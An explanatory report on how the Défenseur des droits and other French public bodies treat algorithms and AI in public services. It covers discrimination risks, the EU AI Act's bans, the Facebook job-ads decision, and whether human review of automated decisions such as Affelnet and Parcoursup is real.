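# The Défenseur des droits and other French public bodies on algorithms, AI and rights

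## Which French public bodies advise on AI and rights, and what can each of them do?

The Défenseur des droits ("defender of rights") is France's independent rights ombudsman and equality body. The constitution has provided for it since 2008. In 2011 it took over the work of the general ombudsman, the children's ombudsman, the anti-discrimination authority and the police ethics commission. It handles complaints about public services, discrimination, children's rights and police conduct, and it protects whistleblowers. The person who heads it is also called the Défenseur des droits.

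Algorithms concern the Défenseur des droits largely because public services use them. People cannot avoid the tax office as they can usually avoid a private company whose software they dislike. The Défenseur's *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) reproduces a list of four kinds of use drawn up by Etalab, the department of the state's digital directorate (Dinum) in charge of open data and guidance on public algorithms. Some algorithms calculate an entitlement or an amount from fixed rules, some match people with places, in crèches or universities for example, some predict a risk such as tax fraud, and some help members of the public choose, for instance, which employers to write to.

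Four other public texts cover many of the same topics as the Défenseur's reports: the Villani report of 2018, Etalab's guide of 2019, and two texts of 2022, an opinion from the national human rights commission (CNCDH) and a study by the Conseil d'État. Like the Défenseur's reports, none of them is binding. They differ in who asked for the text, whom it addresses, and what other powers its author has.

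### Algorithms and individual decisions

An individual administrative decision is a decision by a public body about a named person or organisation, such as a benefit award, a school place or a tax bill. An algorithm is a finite and unambiguous series of steps that turns inputs into a result. The Défenseur takes that definition from the work of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and the Cada, the commission that gives non-binding opinions on access to administrative documents. The definition is very broad and includes, for example, a spreadsheet that works out a benefit from set criteria without using AI.

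The Défenseur des droits calls an algorithm closed when people have written all of its instructions. Learning algorithms, which are the foundation of AI systems, derive their own rules from training data. The transparency duties in the CRPA, the code governing relations between the public and the administration, apply to both kinds whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision.

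A decision is fully automated when it rests on the algorithm's result alone. The standard example is income tax, where a program applies the tax scale to the household's figures and no official considers the case. A decision is partially automated when a human also has real influence on it. For example, software can help calculate the benefit that compensates people for the costs of a disability (*prestation de compensation du handicap*), but a team of professionals assesses what help the person needs, and a commission decides on the award.

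This distinction has legal consequences. A 1978 law banned fully automated individual decisions in public administration. In 2018 the government wanted to use them more widely and argued, citing income tax, that protecting people's rights did not always require human intervention. Parliament kept the ban in principle but added exceptions, which the Défenseur considers wide. An administration may now decide by algorithm alone if it informs the person, keeps control of the processing, provides human intervention when the person appeals, and does not base the decision on "sensitive" data such as ethnic origin or health. Disability compensation would probably not qualify, since it depends on the applicant's health.

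### The Défenseur's powers and its work on algorithms

Anyone who thinks a public service has infringed their rights can complain to the Défenseur free of charge, and the institution can also open a case itself. It can demand documents and explanations, question people and inspect premises. Its decisions usually consist of recommendations, and it cannot annul a school allocation, fine an agency or switch off a system. If an administration ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can formally call on it to act by a deadline. If that fails too, its last resort is to publish a special report.

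The Défenseur's right to submit observations to courts arguably matters more, because a judge who agrees with its reading of a case can strike the decision down, which the Défenseur cannot do itself.

Complaints are an awkward way of finding out about algorithms, though. The Défenseur des droits acknowledged in 2024 that it still received few on the subject, because people contest the result of a decision and do not see the process behind it. Some of those that did arrive pointed to problems that looked systemic, notably with Affelnet, the procedure that allocates pupils to lycées. This helps to explain why so much of the institution's work here takes the form of guides and reports:

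- **2015:** a guide for employers on recruiting with digital tools without discriminating.
- **2017:** a report on the fight against welfare fraud and its cost to the rights of claimants.
- **2020:** a report, prepared with the CNIL, on the risk that algorithms automate discrimination.
- **2021:** a report on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, and fundamental rights.
- **2024:** *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics*, on individual administrative decisions, with human intervention and transparency as its two themes.

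The 2024 report is addressed to the government, parliament, public managers, associations and the users of public services. Its scope is narrower than its title suggests, because the Défenseur expressly left a full treatment of discrimination and other risks to later work.

Claire Hédon was the Défenseure when the institution issued the 2021 and 2024 reports. Her non-renewable six-year term began in July 2020. Her successor is François-Noël Buffet, previously a senator for the conservative party Les Républicains. President Macron proposed him on 7 July 2026 (Élysée, *Proposition de nomination de François-Noël Buffet en qualité de Défenseur des droits*, 2026). Two weeks later, members of parliament endorsed him by 43 votes to 39 (Clavier, *Défenseur des droits : le Parlement valide la nomination de François-Noël Buffet*, 2026). Many associations and left-wing politicians had denounced the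 choice, according to RTL's *Sénateur LR, positions dénoncées par la gauche… Qui est François-Noël Buffet* (2026).

Buffet has so far kept to the institution's existing position on algorithms. On 18 November 2026 the new Défenseur presented a report on children's rights in the digital age, with 23 recommendations. LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026) recounts that one of them concerns the national platform for university admissions, which pupils had been protesting against. Buffet asked the education ministries to guarantee real human intervention in school and university allocation, ensure that the criteria of universities' local algorithms are made public, and stop the use of an applicant's lycée as a criterion. The report repeats criticisms from the institution's earlier decisions. It appeared only four months after Buffet's appointment, so staff had probably begun it under Hédon, which makes it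 weak evidence of Buffet's own priorities.

### The other four texts and their authors

The Villani report is the oldest of the four and the most political in origin. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who was then a member of parliament for the governing party, to lead the work. The report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, came out in March 2018, and President Macron announced a national AI strategy the next day. Villani's mission ended with the report and no institution was left to follow it up, so the report's influence depended entirely on what the government chose to take from it.

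Etalab published its guide to public algorithms in 2019 for every administration, and every organisation with a public service mission, that designs or runs an algorithm. The guide explains how to apply the existing rules, especially those on transparency. It creates no duties of its own, but an administration that ignores it may well be breaking the CRPA. Etalab is part of the state it advises and has no power to punish such breaches.

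The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's national human rights institution, advises the government and parliament. Unlike the Défenseur, it does not investigate individual complaints. Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues observe in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* that the CNCDH describes itself as independent but is not on parliament's statutory list of independent authorities. It took up AI on its own initiative, and its members voted unanimously for an opinion with 19 recommendations, which it presented on 7 April 2022 in *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains*. In the opinion, the CNCDH asked France to press for a stricter legal framework in the negotiations on the AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024.

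According to the Défenseur des droits' *Négociations sur le futur règlement sur l’IA* (2023), the two institutions had each made their own contribution to those negotiations by December 2023, and both wanted the regulation to take account of fundamental rights and non-discrimination law.

The Conseil d'État is the government's legal adviser and France's highest administrative court. The prime minister commissioned its study, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022). The Conseil adopted the study on 31 March 2022, a week before the CNCDH presented its opinion, and released it on 30 August. The two bodies were writing about the same draft regulation at the same time, but their tone differed sharply. The CNCDH warned of major negative effects on fundamental rights and of gaps in the law. In the press release for its study, the Conseil called many fears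 about AI exaggerated and argued for a determined policy of using it in public services, subject to principles that include human primacy and non-discrimination.

The Conseil d'État's studies do not bind ministers or courts. But lawyers have good reason to read them closely, because the Conseil d'État is also a court and may eventually hear a challenge to an administrative decision.

### Who supervises AI in France now

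The study's one large institutional proposal was the Conseil d'État's call for a "deep transformation" of the CNIL into the national authority responsible for regulating AI systems, especially public ones. Whenever an algorithm processes personal data, the CNIL can investigate, order changes and, in many cases, impose fines. It already had these powers at the time of the proposal, which would have extended its role to AI as such.

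More than four years later, France still does not have the single strong authority that the 2022 study proposed. The AI Act let each member state choose its own supervisors, including the market surveillance authorities that check whether AI systems comply, but set a deadline of 2 August 2025, which France missed. In September 2025 the economy ministry published a plan that divided the work among many existing regulators. The CNIL would get a large share, but the consumer protection and competition directorate (DGCCRF) would coordinate.

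Turning such a plan into law is proving slow. According to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026), the economy minister presented a bill on 25 November 2026 to adapt French law to a range of European rules. Its 52 articles cover the AI Act, foreign investment screening, environmental crime and other subjects. The headline of actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, with some reason, since parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of the same type on 3 December. The Conseil d'État, this time acting as legal adviser, gave its opinion in *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit*, which the government released alongside the bill.

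France does not yet appear to have a complete set of AI supervisors. An unofficial guide for businesses by Agent Liability (2026) names the CNIL and the DGCCRF as the practical contacts, which is consistent with the ministry's plan. Before the statute is in place, the CNIL has already made AI one of the three priorities in its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028, as a committee of the Assemblée nationale heard. Part of that work is to make data protection law and the AI Act work together.

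### Access to documents under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act also gives powers to national authorities that protect fundamental rights, even if they do not supervise AI. They can request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems when they need it to carry out their mandate. High-risk uses include education, employment, access to essential public services, law enforcement, immigration and justice. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were violated, these authorities can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

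This would be a useful addition for the Défenseur. It can already demand documents from an administration under investigation, but only if they exist, and the Act requires developers to write them.

Each country had to publish a list of its Article 77 authorities by 2 November 2024. Glacis (2026), a commercial vendor, names the Défenseur as one of the French authorities, but a vendor's page is weak evidence of an official designation. The claim is still plausible, because Article 77 covers bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights obligations, and the Défenseur is an equality body with powers of investigation. The CNCDH fits less well because its job is to advise, and its status under Article 77 is unconfirmed.

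The starting date of Article 77 has also become less clear. Under the 2024 text, it applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, and negotiators rushed the AI part through so that they could postpone some of the obligations due on that day, as a report by the Sénat explains. According to JSS's *AI Act* (2026), part of the Act took effect on 2 August and other dates were postponed. It is uncertain whether Article 77's was among them. This may not matter much at first, because a right to see documentation is of little use until developers are required to produce it. The Commission's proposal would also have sent requests through the market surveillance authorities, which France has been slow to appoint.

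The AI Act's rules will take longest to apply fully to public services. The Défenseur des droits noted that, under the original timetable, the rules for high-risk uses such as education and essential public services would not all apply until 2030. The Act also covers only AI systems. It does not cover closed algorithms that merely execute rules written by officials, such as the one that calculates income tax. For these, the Défenseur has to rely on the powers of investigation it has held since 2011.

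## How would they prevent discrimination, and which uses would they ban?

The Défenseur des droits, the CNCDH, the Conseil d'État and Villani all accept that algorithms can discriminate. They disagree about what an organisation should have to do before using one, and about whether some uses are harmful enough to ban.

### How an algorithm discriminates without a protected trait

The crudest form of algorithmic discrimination is the explicit use of a prohibited criterion, such as a rule that lowers women's scores. *Algorithmes* (2020), a joint declaration by the Défenseur des droits and the CNIL, is mostly about less visible mechanisms.

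Training data can leave people out. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 1% of light-skinned men and up to 35% of dark-skinned women. The Défenseur des droits blames training data in which most faces were white and male. (It also attributes the figures to Amazon's Rekognition, which is a mistake, since the 2018 study tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii.)

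Complete data can also lead to discrimination, because it records past discrimination. Women hold fewer senior posts than men and earn less. A recruitment algorithm that learns from employment records could infer that women are less productive and recommend fewer of them.

Deleting the column marked "sex" or "origin" does not prevent discrimination, because other variables can act as proxies, meaning they correlate with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it. The Défenseur's example is the lycée an applicant attended, which some universities' algorithms took into account. Housing and schools in the Paris region are so segregated that this criterion could indirectly penalise young people from immigrant families. Often it takes a combination of variables to reveal a trait. The American retailer Target, for example, built a model that identified pregnant customers from their purchases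 of 25 products.

Some systems make their own data more biased. PredPol, a program many police forces have used, predicts where crime will occur, largely from records of past offences. Police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The program sends them back to those neighbourhoods, where they record new offences that feed the next prediction.

Victims usually cannot see this discrimination. Suppose a tool rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men. A rejected woman cannot know whether a fair tool would have accepted her, because the pattern appears only in the totals. Finding it requires comparing groups, and therefore knowing who belongs to each. A biased algorithm also applies the same bias to every file, not just to those a single prejudiced official would handle.

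### Why data protection law leaves a gap

Data protection law gives special protection to "sensitive" data, including data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. French discrimination law also covers grounds that are not sensitive data, including sex, family situation, economic vulnerability and place of residence. These four grounds accounted for about a tenth of the 6,362 discrimination complaints the Défenseur des droits received in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, though most of those complaints presumably had nothing to do with algorithms.

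The gap matters most for fully automated decisions. The ban on basing them on sensitive data does not stop an administration from using an applicant's marital status or neighbourhood. Benefits offices hold this sort of information, and both can be good proxies for origin or poverty.

Privacy law can still stop a bad system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, an algorithm that estimated how likely people were to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government had admitted that SyRI targeted neighbourhoods with many welfare recipients, without evidence that fraud was more common there. But the Défenseur des droits notes that the court relied on the right to private life and on SyRI's lack of transparency. Those grounds might not have stopped a better documented system that targeted the same neighbourhoods.

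The CNCDH's *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* (2022) identifies another gap that discrimination law does not close. An algorithm can sort people into new groups that no law protects. In an example the CNCDH takes from the CNIL, a health insurer could charge a different price to dog owners aged 35 to 40 who live in the Paris region and exercise at least twice a week. Dog ownership is not a protected ground, and the data behind the prediction need not identify anyone.

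### Who should look for bias, and when?

In 2018, the Villani report proposed a "discrimination impact assessment", modelled on the privacy assessments that organisations already had to complete before some kinds of data processing. It also proposed a body of public experts who could audit algorithms and databases during court cases, during investigations by independent authorities or at the request of the Défenseur des droits. This second proposal was more useful for the Défenseur, which can demand an algorithm's code but then needs someone who can test it.

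Two years later the Défenseur des droits credited Villani with an early warning and complained that designers and buyers were still not vigilant enough. In its 2020 declaration, it calls for training both groups, since data scientists often know little about discrimination law and the organisations that buy their tools know little about algorithms. It also calls for more transparency and for European research, because most studies of bias concerned American systems. It then discusses impact assessments, citing Canada, which had required them of federal institutions since April 2020. France could either add discrimination to the existing privacy assessment or require an assessment for every algorithm.

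An assessment before launch cannot catch everything, especially if the system keeps learning. The Défenseur and the CNIL therefore wanted regular checks after deployment, like the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The comparison fits because drug regulators also look for harms that appear only across many patients. But the declaration leaves open how anyone would prove discrimination and whether audits would be enough.

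The CNCDH's recommendations 9 to 11 define responsibilities more precisely. The draft AI Act placed most duties on suppliers and relied on a central list of high-risk uses, which could take six months to amend. The CNCDH wanted the user, meaning the organisation that deploys the system, to assess the risks as well, because it chooses the purpose and the settings. The user would state the system's purpose, identify the rights at stake, and explain why the system is necessary, suitable and proportionate.

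The result of the assessment would determine how much consultation was required. A system that affects people's rights would require consultation with staff representatives and associations of users, including disadvantaged people. For software that manages staff leave, consultation would be optional. If the risk was low, the user would only have to hand over the assessment on request. Oversight after launch would also depend on the risk, and where it was significant, the people affected would take part in tests and surveys.

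The weak point is that each organisation grades the risk of the system it wants to use. It has a motive to grade the risk low, and if it does, it avoids most of the outside scrutiny that might show the risk is higher. Villani's public auditors would have been a useful check on this.

The Conseil d'État took a different route. The full text of its study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), sets out seven principles for trustworthy public AI:

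1. **Human primacy:** AI serves a public interest, any interference with rights is proportionate to the benefit, and humans supervise the system and answer for its errors.
2. **Performance:** automation must not make the service worse.
3. **Equity and non-discrimination:** designers choose a definition of fairness, record it and prevent unintended discrimination.
4. **Transparency:** people know when an administration uses AI on them and can get an explanation, and the authorities can audit the system.
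5. **Security:** the administration prevents cyberattacks and deals with their consequences.
6. **Environmental sustainability.**
7. **Strategic autonomy.**

The third principle includes a point that the other bodies largely miss, which is that different definitions of fairness can conflict. In a school with 100 girls and 100 boys, for example, 10 girls and 20 boys might be going to drop out unless someone helps them. A perfect tool would select exactly those 30 pupils, but it would select boys twice as often as girls. If the school selected 15 of each instead, five boys would go without help they need and five girls would get help they do not need. More data will not settle which is fairer, so someone has to choose, and the Conseil d'État wants that choice on record.

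The Conseil also recommends critical analysis during training and deployment, awareness training for officials and perhaps more socially diverse design teams. But it accepts that the seven principles have to be balanced against each other. Non-discrimination is a legal duty, and listing it alongside performance and strategic autonomy makes it look more negotiable than it is.

### The case for using more AI

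The Conseil d'État's main argument is that under-using AI also harms people, because slow or inconsistent public services are bad for everyone who depends on them. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* lists many expected benefits. AI can shorten the wait for a benefit or a building permit, answer questions at night, and identify people who are not claiming what they are entitled to. It can spot struggling companies early enough to help them, and help regulators keep up with the companies they supervise. It can also do jobs that would require an unrealistic number of officials, such as finding one face among thousands of photographs. Officials freed from repetitive work could spend their time on difficult cases and on people who need help in person.

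The Conseil also expects people to be treated more equally, because a program applies the same rules to identical cases that two officials may decide differently. The risks looked manageable in 2022, since France was introducing AI gradually and few decisions were fully automated.

The Défenseur's figures support part of this. In its survey, 61% of people reported difficulties with administrative procedures in 2024, up from 39% in 2016. It received more than 50,000 complaints about the rights of foreigners in 2025, mostly about residence permits, and says most of the permit cases were simple renewals. Faster processing would surely help with those. But the Défenseur blames much of people's difficulty on earlier digitisation, which was designed as if everyone were available, independent and online. More than half of the public say they struggle to complete online procedures alone.

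The CNCDH's opinion contains answers to the study, though it was not written as a reply. Consistency is good only if the rule is fair, as the Défenseur and the CNIL had already argued. The CNCDH also doubted that human supervision would always work. It thought judges were so overworked that, even with training and a clear explanation of the algorithm, they might almost always adopt the machine's results. The Conseil d'État recognises this tendency, known as automation bias, but has more faith in supervision as a remedy.

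The disagreement is sharpest over surveillance. The CNCDH wanted to ban facial recognition in public places because people who believe that the police can identify them may stay away from a demonstration. A more accurate system would only strengthen that belief, and better data and closer supervision do not address the problem.

The Conseil d'État's case is strong for permits and benefits, where delay does harm and people can contest the result. It is much weaker for mass surveillance, which the study includes among the fears it calls "largely exaggerated".

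### Which uses should the law ban?

The Conseil d'État holds that no field of public action is closed to AI, or should be in principle, but that each system must pass a proportionality test. Its examples of systems already in use include facial recognition of suspects and victims by the criminal police. The CNCDH applies a similar test to whole categories of use and concludes that some should be illegal.

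The CNCDH's recommendations 4 to 8 respond to the bans in the draft AI Act. The CNCDH wanted to prohibit online interfaces that manipulate people to their detriment by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The draft banned social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personality) only when public authorities were responsible for it, and the CNCDH wanted the ban to cover companies too.

The draft's ban on remote biometric identification covered only live use by law enforcement, with exceptions that included the pursuit of suspects for more than thirty types of offence. The CNCDH wanted to ban the technology generally in publicly accessible spaces, including its use on recorded images. It would make an exception for preventing a serious and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or to vital infrastructure. In its reasoning, the CNCDH also accepts searches for specific victims, such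 as missing children, but its recommendation omits them.

The CNCDH would also ban emotion recognition, because there is no solid evidence that software can read a person's feelings from their face. It made an exception for tools that increase people's independence or help them exercise their rights, such as learning aids for disabled people. This exception is hard to reconcile with the scientific objection, since a good purpose doesn't make the software more reliable.

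The CNCDH asks only for further reflection on AI in the courts (Recommendation 7), although it considers machine learning too opaque even for calculating compensation. French law already forbids courts from using automated profiling as the basis for a decision that assesses someone's behaviour.

The Défenseur des droits' *Technologies biométriques* (2021) describes the rapid spread of biometric technologies in the public and private sectors, including in recruitment and staff management. It argued that organisations should assess the effects of these systems on equality and police ethics from the outset, as well as on privacy, the usual concern. In a reform proposal, the Défenseur des droits (2023) asked parliament to ban all biometric assessment of emotions, without the CNCDH's exception.

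### Joint advocacy and the AI Act

The CNCDH's opinion draws a good deal on the Défenseur's work, citing it on welfare fraud, algorithmic discrimination, biometrics and the digitisation of public services. It takes from the 2020 declaration both the point that bias is easier to see across groups and the comparison with medicines. Where the two institutions make the same argument, their judgements are not fully independent, because the CNCDH was partly relying on the Défenseur.

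In June 2022, the Défenseur and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies to which it belongs, published a joint opinion on the draft regulation, *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022). LégiSocial's *Intelligence artificielle et principe de non-discrimination* (2022) reproduces the main recommendations, which include enforceable equality duties for everyone who designs or uses AI, equality impact assessments before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, and accessible complaint procedures. National AI supervisors would also have to consult equality bodies. The Défenseur and Equinet objected to defining "risk" as product safety law does, since a product can work exactly as designed and still discriminate.

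The CNCDH and the Défenseure worked together in late 2023, during the final negotiations between the EU institutions. On 20 November, 60 equality bodies and human rights institutions issued a joint statement. Indecosa's *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023) reproduces the four points on which the two French bodies insisted: more bans, individual and collective rights of appeal, a fundamental rights impact assessment by organisations that deploy AI, and independent control of foundation models, the large models on which many other systems rely. The last point conflicted with the position of their own government, which had just argued, along with Germany and Italy, for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models.

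The bans in the AI Act took effect in February 2025. The table compares the 2024 text with what the two bodies had requested.

| Use | CNCDH, 2022 | Défenseure and CNCDH, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban interfaces that exploit users' vulnerabilities to their detriment | Not among the four points | Banned if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Ban, public and private | Not among the four points | Banned, public and private, if it leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment |
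| Biometric identification in public | Ban, live or recorded, with narrow exceptions | Ban | Banned only for live use by law enforcement, with exceptions for victims, serious threats and suspects in 16 types of offence |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except to support independence or rights | Ban | Banned only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | No specific recommendation | Ban | Banned if it infers traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation |
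| Predictive policing | No specific recommendation | Ban | Banned only if it predicts that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality |

The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

The French bodies came closest to a clear success on social scoring, though they cannot take all the credit because European data protection authorities had made the same demand in 2021. They got much less on policing. The policing ban generally does not cover software like PredPol, because it predicts where crime will happen without singling out individuals.

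Their other demands also had mixed results. The Act sets binding rules for foundation models. It also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems, but mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that assess individual customers. It does not require the consultation that the CNCDH wanted.

### The Facebook decision

In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits decided a complaint about a specific algorithm, which neither the CNCDH nor Etalab has the power to do. The algorithm was Facebook's, and the Défenseur could examine a private company's system because its anti-discrimination mandate is not limited to public services.

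The complaint came from two French women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, working with the campaign group Global Witness. Global Witness had found in 2023 that Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and advertisements for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. An individual can hardly ever produce this kind of evidence, because a woman who never sees an advertisement does not know that she has missed it.

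The Défenseur concluded that the system treated users differently because of their gender, and that this was indirect discrimination based on sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Because it does not require intent, the concept is well suited to algorithms. The Défenseur could reach its finding without proof that an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company, wanted to keep women out of garage jobs.

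The French rights watchdog's decision of 10 October consisted of recommendations, although Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) calls it a ruling. The recommendations were addressed to Meta Ireland and Facebook France, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The companies had three months to make the distribution of job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing" its options.

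The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached the same conclusion earlier in 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm, the institute applied national legislation based on European equal treatment law. The agreement between the two bodies strengthens the legal argument more than the factual evidence, since Global Witness was behind both complaints.

If Meta does not comply, the Défenseur can then only publish a special report or submit observations in court. A judge would give its findings more weight than an advisory body's opinion, because the findings concern a named company and a particular system.

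## When does a human being really take the decision?

An official can sign a decision without having taken it. If software produced the result and the official merely confirmed it, the Défenseur des droits regards the decision as fully automated, and stricter rules should then apply. It is hard to prove whether this happened, because the signature looks the same either way.

### What the law requires

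The 1978 ban reflected a concern about judgement. A report for the Sénat's law committee warned against using automated processes where "nuance, not to say delicacy" was required. Today the ban covers decisions that have legal effects on people or significantly affect them, including most decisions by a benefits office or school authority.

The 2018 exception lets an administration decide without a human official if it informs the person concerned, keeps control of the processing, provides for human intervention on appeal, and does not rely on sensitive data. According to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), the English edition of the Défenseur des droits' report, the decision is valid only if the administration tells the person that it was automated.

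The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, approved the exception in 2018 but limited it. An administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's oversight and validation. This arguably still allows a machine-learning model that officials train once, check and then freeze. The CNCDH points out that the same decision also requires a human to intervene if the administration cannot disclose how an algorithm works, for reasons such as defence secrecy.

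When an official has a real influence on the result, the ban on using sensitive data no longer applies in the same way. Neither does the data protection duty to explain the algorithm's logic, unless the system profiles people. Administrations therefore have an incentive to describe their decisions as only partially automated. The separate transparency duties in the CRPA apply either way.

It can also be hard to say which step is the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German company that calculated people's credit scores and sent them to banks. It held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even though the bank formally granted or refused the loan. The Défenseur des droits asks what this ruling means for French family benefit offices, which use risk scores to help decide which claimants to inspect.

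### Affelnet and the mark of 0.000

Every year Affelnet allocates hundreds of thousands of pupils to lycées. Families rank the schools they want, and pupils get points for factors including their marks. In each académie, or regional education authority, an algorithm then matches pupils with the available places. Officially the algorithm only helps, because the regulations make the head of the education authority responsible for allocating places, with the assistance of a commission.

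In the first round of 2021, one girl got none of the lycées on her list. Her parents were astonished, given her marks, and asked to see the information behind the decision. Her file showed 0.000 under "school assessments". The académie then corrected the error.

The académie told the Défenseur that a value of 0.000 could mean a pupil had been exempt or absent. The Défenseur answered that this was so unusual that somebody should have checked. The académie supplied no evidence that the commission had intervened or given an opinion, and the Défenseur concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic.

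A complaint like this is good evidence that a safeguard was missing. If nothing in the procedure flagged a zero for this girl, probably nothing would have flagged one for the next pupil in the same académie. But we can't tell from one case how many files contained errors, how often pupils suffered as a result, or whether commissions elsewhere were more careful. The commission may even have looked at her file and missed the zero, though the académie would then presumably have mentioned it.

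The Défenseur went further and said its investigation suggested that Affelnet decisions might be fully automated on a massive scale, at least for some pupils. That is plausible given the numbers, but confirming it would take figures from the académies on how many files their commissions opened and how many results they changed. More complaints would be a poor substitute, because a family that expects a refusal has less reason to question it. These parents noticed the mistake because their daughter had good marks.

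### Ranking 14,777 applications in a month

University admissions raise the same doubt on a larger scale. *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue* (Boero, 2026) reports that Parcoursup, the national platform, had a record 1,046,000 candidates in 2026. Applicants first enter their choices on the platform. Each institution's admissions board then ranks its applications, often with a tool supplied by the ministry or an algorithm of its own. Finally, the platform matches the rankings with the applicants' choices and sends out offers.

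At the second stage, someone is supposed to judge the applicant. In 2020, in a case mainly about disclosing the ranking criteria, the Conseil constitutionnel held that a university cannot base its decision exclusively on an algorithm. The board, and then the head of the institution, must assess the merits of each application. The Conseil did not specify how thorough that assessment has to be.

In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications for a single law degree. Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas received 13,084 and Paris Descartes 9,841. Admissions boards have about a month. At five minutes per file, the Paris 1 applications would take more than 1,200 hours, or a month of full-time work for eight or nine people. A university could do that if it made admissions a priority, but academics usually have to fit them around teaching.

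A senator said in 2019 that the algorithm at Paris Descartes had eliminated a significant proportion of applicants in the first ranking without any human involvement. If so, applicants far down the list received a fully automated refusal, although a board may well have examined the borderline candidates carefully in the same procedure.

The Défenseur des droits sees a considerable gap between what the law describes and what universities do. It does not blame the boards, whose task it considers partly impossible.

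### Decisions made in the design

Humans also influence these results by choosing which criteria the algorithm uses. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective institute of political studies, built its own ranking algorithm. It considers how far an applicant's marks are above or below the class average, rather than relying only on the marks themselves. A pupil with 16 out of 20 in a class that averages 15 has a better mark than one with 15 in a class that averages 10, but the second pupil is much further above the class average.

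The algorithm also favours students with grants, beyond the legal quota, and applicants from lycées in the "cordées de la réussite", a programme that encourages wider access to higher education. In 2023 the institute's algorithm and the ministry's tool produced very different groups of eligible applicants:

| Share of eligible applicants | Sciences Po Bordeaux's algorithm | Ministry's tool |
|---|---|---|
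| "Cordées de la réussite" pupils | 19% | 3% |
| Students with grants | 12% | 5% |
| Students from overseas France | 8.5% | 3.5% |

Vincent Tiberj, the professor who designed the algorithm, calls this "a sociological choice". Part of the difference arises because the algorithm explicitly favours two of these groups, and the figures do not separate that from the effect of comparing pupils with their class average. The choice also disadvantages some pupils, such as good pupils in classes where everyone is good. Relying on marks alone is a choice too, and most institutions are content with the ministry's tool.

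This kind of human control is real, and it probably affects more applicants than any later check of individual files. But it cannot replace that check, because however carefully a committee debates the weight of class averages, it will not notice that one girl's marks are missing.

### Why officials follow the machine

Even an official who opens the file may add little to the decision. Automation bias can lead the official to approve the system's result too readily, and anchoring bias makes it hard to get past that result when the official sees it first. According to *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, these two biases can quietly turn a tool meant to support decisions into one that takes them.

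Fear of blame also pushes officials to accept a system's recommendations. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whom the Défenseur cites, argues that an official who rejects a recommendation may have to justify this to a manager, while one who accepts it does not have to explain anything. If both are wrong, the one who followed the system will seem less at fault. Critics also warn that officials can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they only partly control.

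### Three ways to test human involvement

The Conseil d'État raised the problem in 2014, in a study of digital technology and fundamental rights. It proposed non-binding official guidance (soft law) listing criteria for deciding whether human intervention was real. Ten years later, the Défenseur observed that this guidance still did not exist.

In its 2022 study, the Conseil suggested checking how often officials approve the machine's results. A rate close to 100% is a warning sign, but it proves little by itself, because people should usually follow a very accurate system. Suppose Affelnet had the wrong marks for one pupil in 10,000. A commission that caught every error would still approve 99.99% of the results, almost the same as the 100% approved by a commission that never opened a file.

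The Conseil d'État therefore wants an overall assessment of whether officials had the time and skills to form their own view, and whether they considered anything besides the recommendation. If not, the decision is automated, even if an official signed it. This test is sensible for a judge who has the evidence, but an applicant will rarely know how long an official spent on the file.

The CNCDH wants human intervention, in varying degrees, for all algorithmic processing that affects people's rights, and is less concerned with where automation begins. This would include processing of anonymised data, which the present ban does not cover. The risk would determine whether one person or a panel checks the result, what training and information they need, and whether they step in before the decision or only when someone asks. People could also have a human review any decision with significant consequences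 for them, even if the algorithm had only contributed to it. This would help someone whose first human decision-maker had approved the algorithm's result without examining it.

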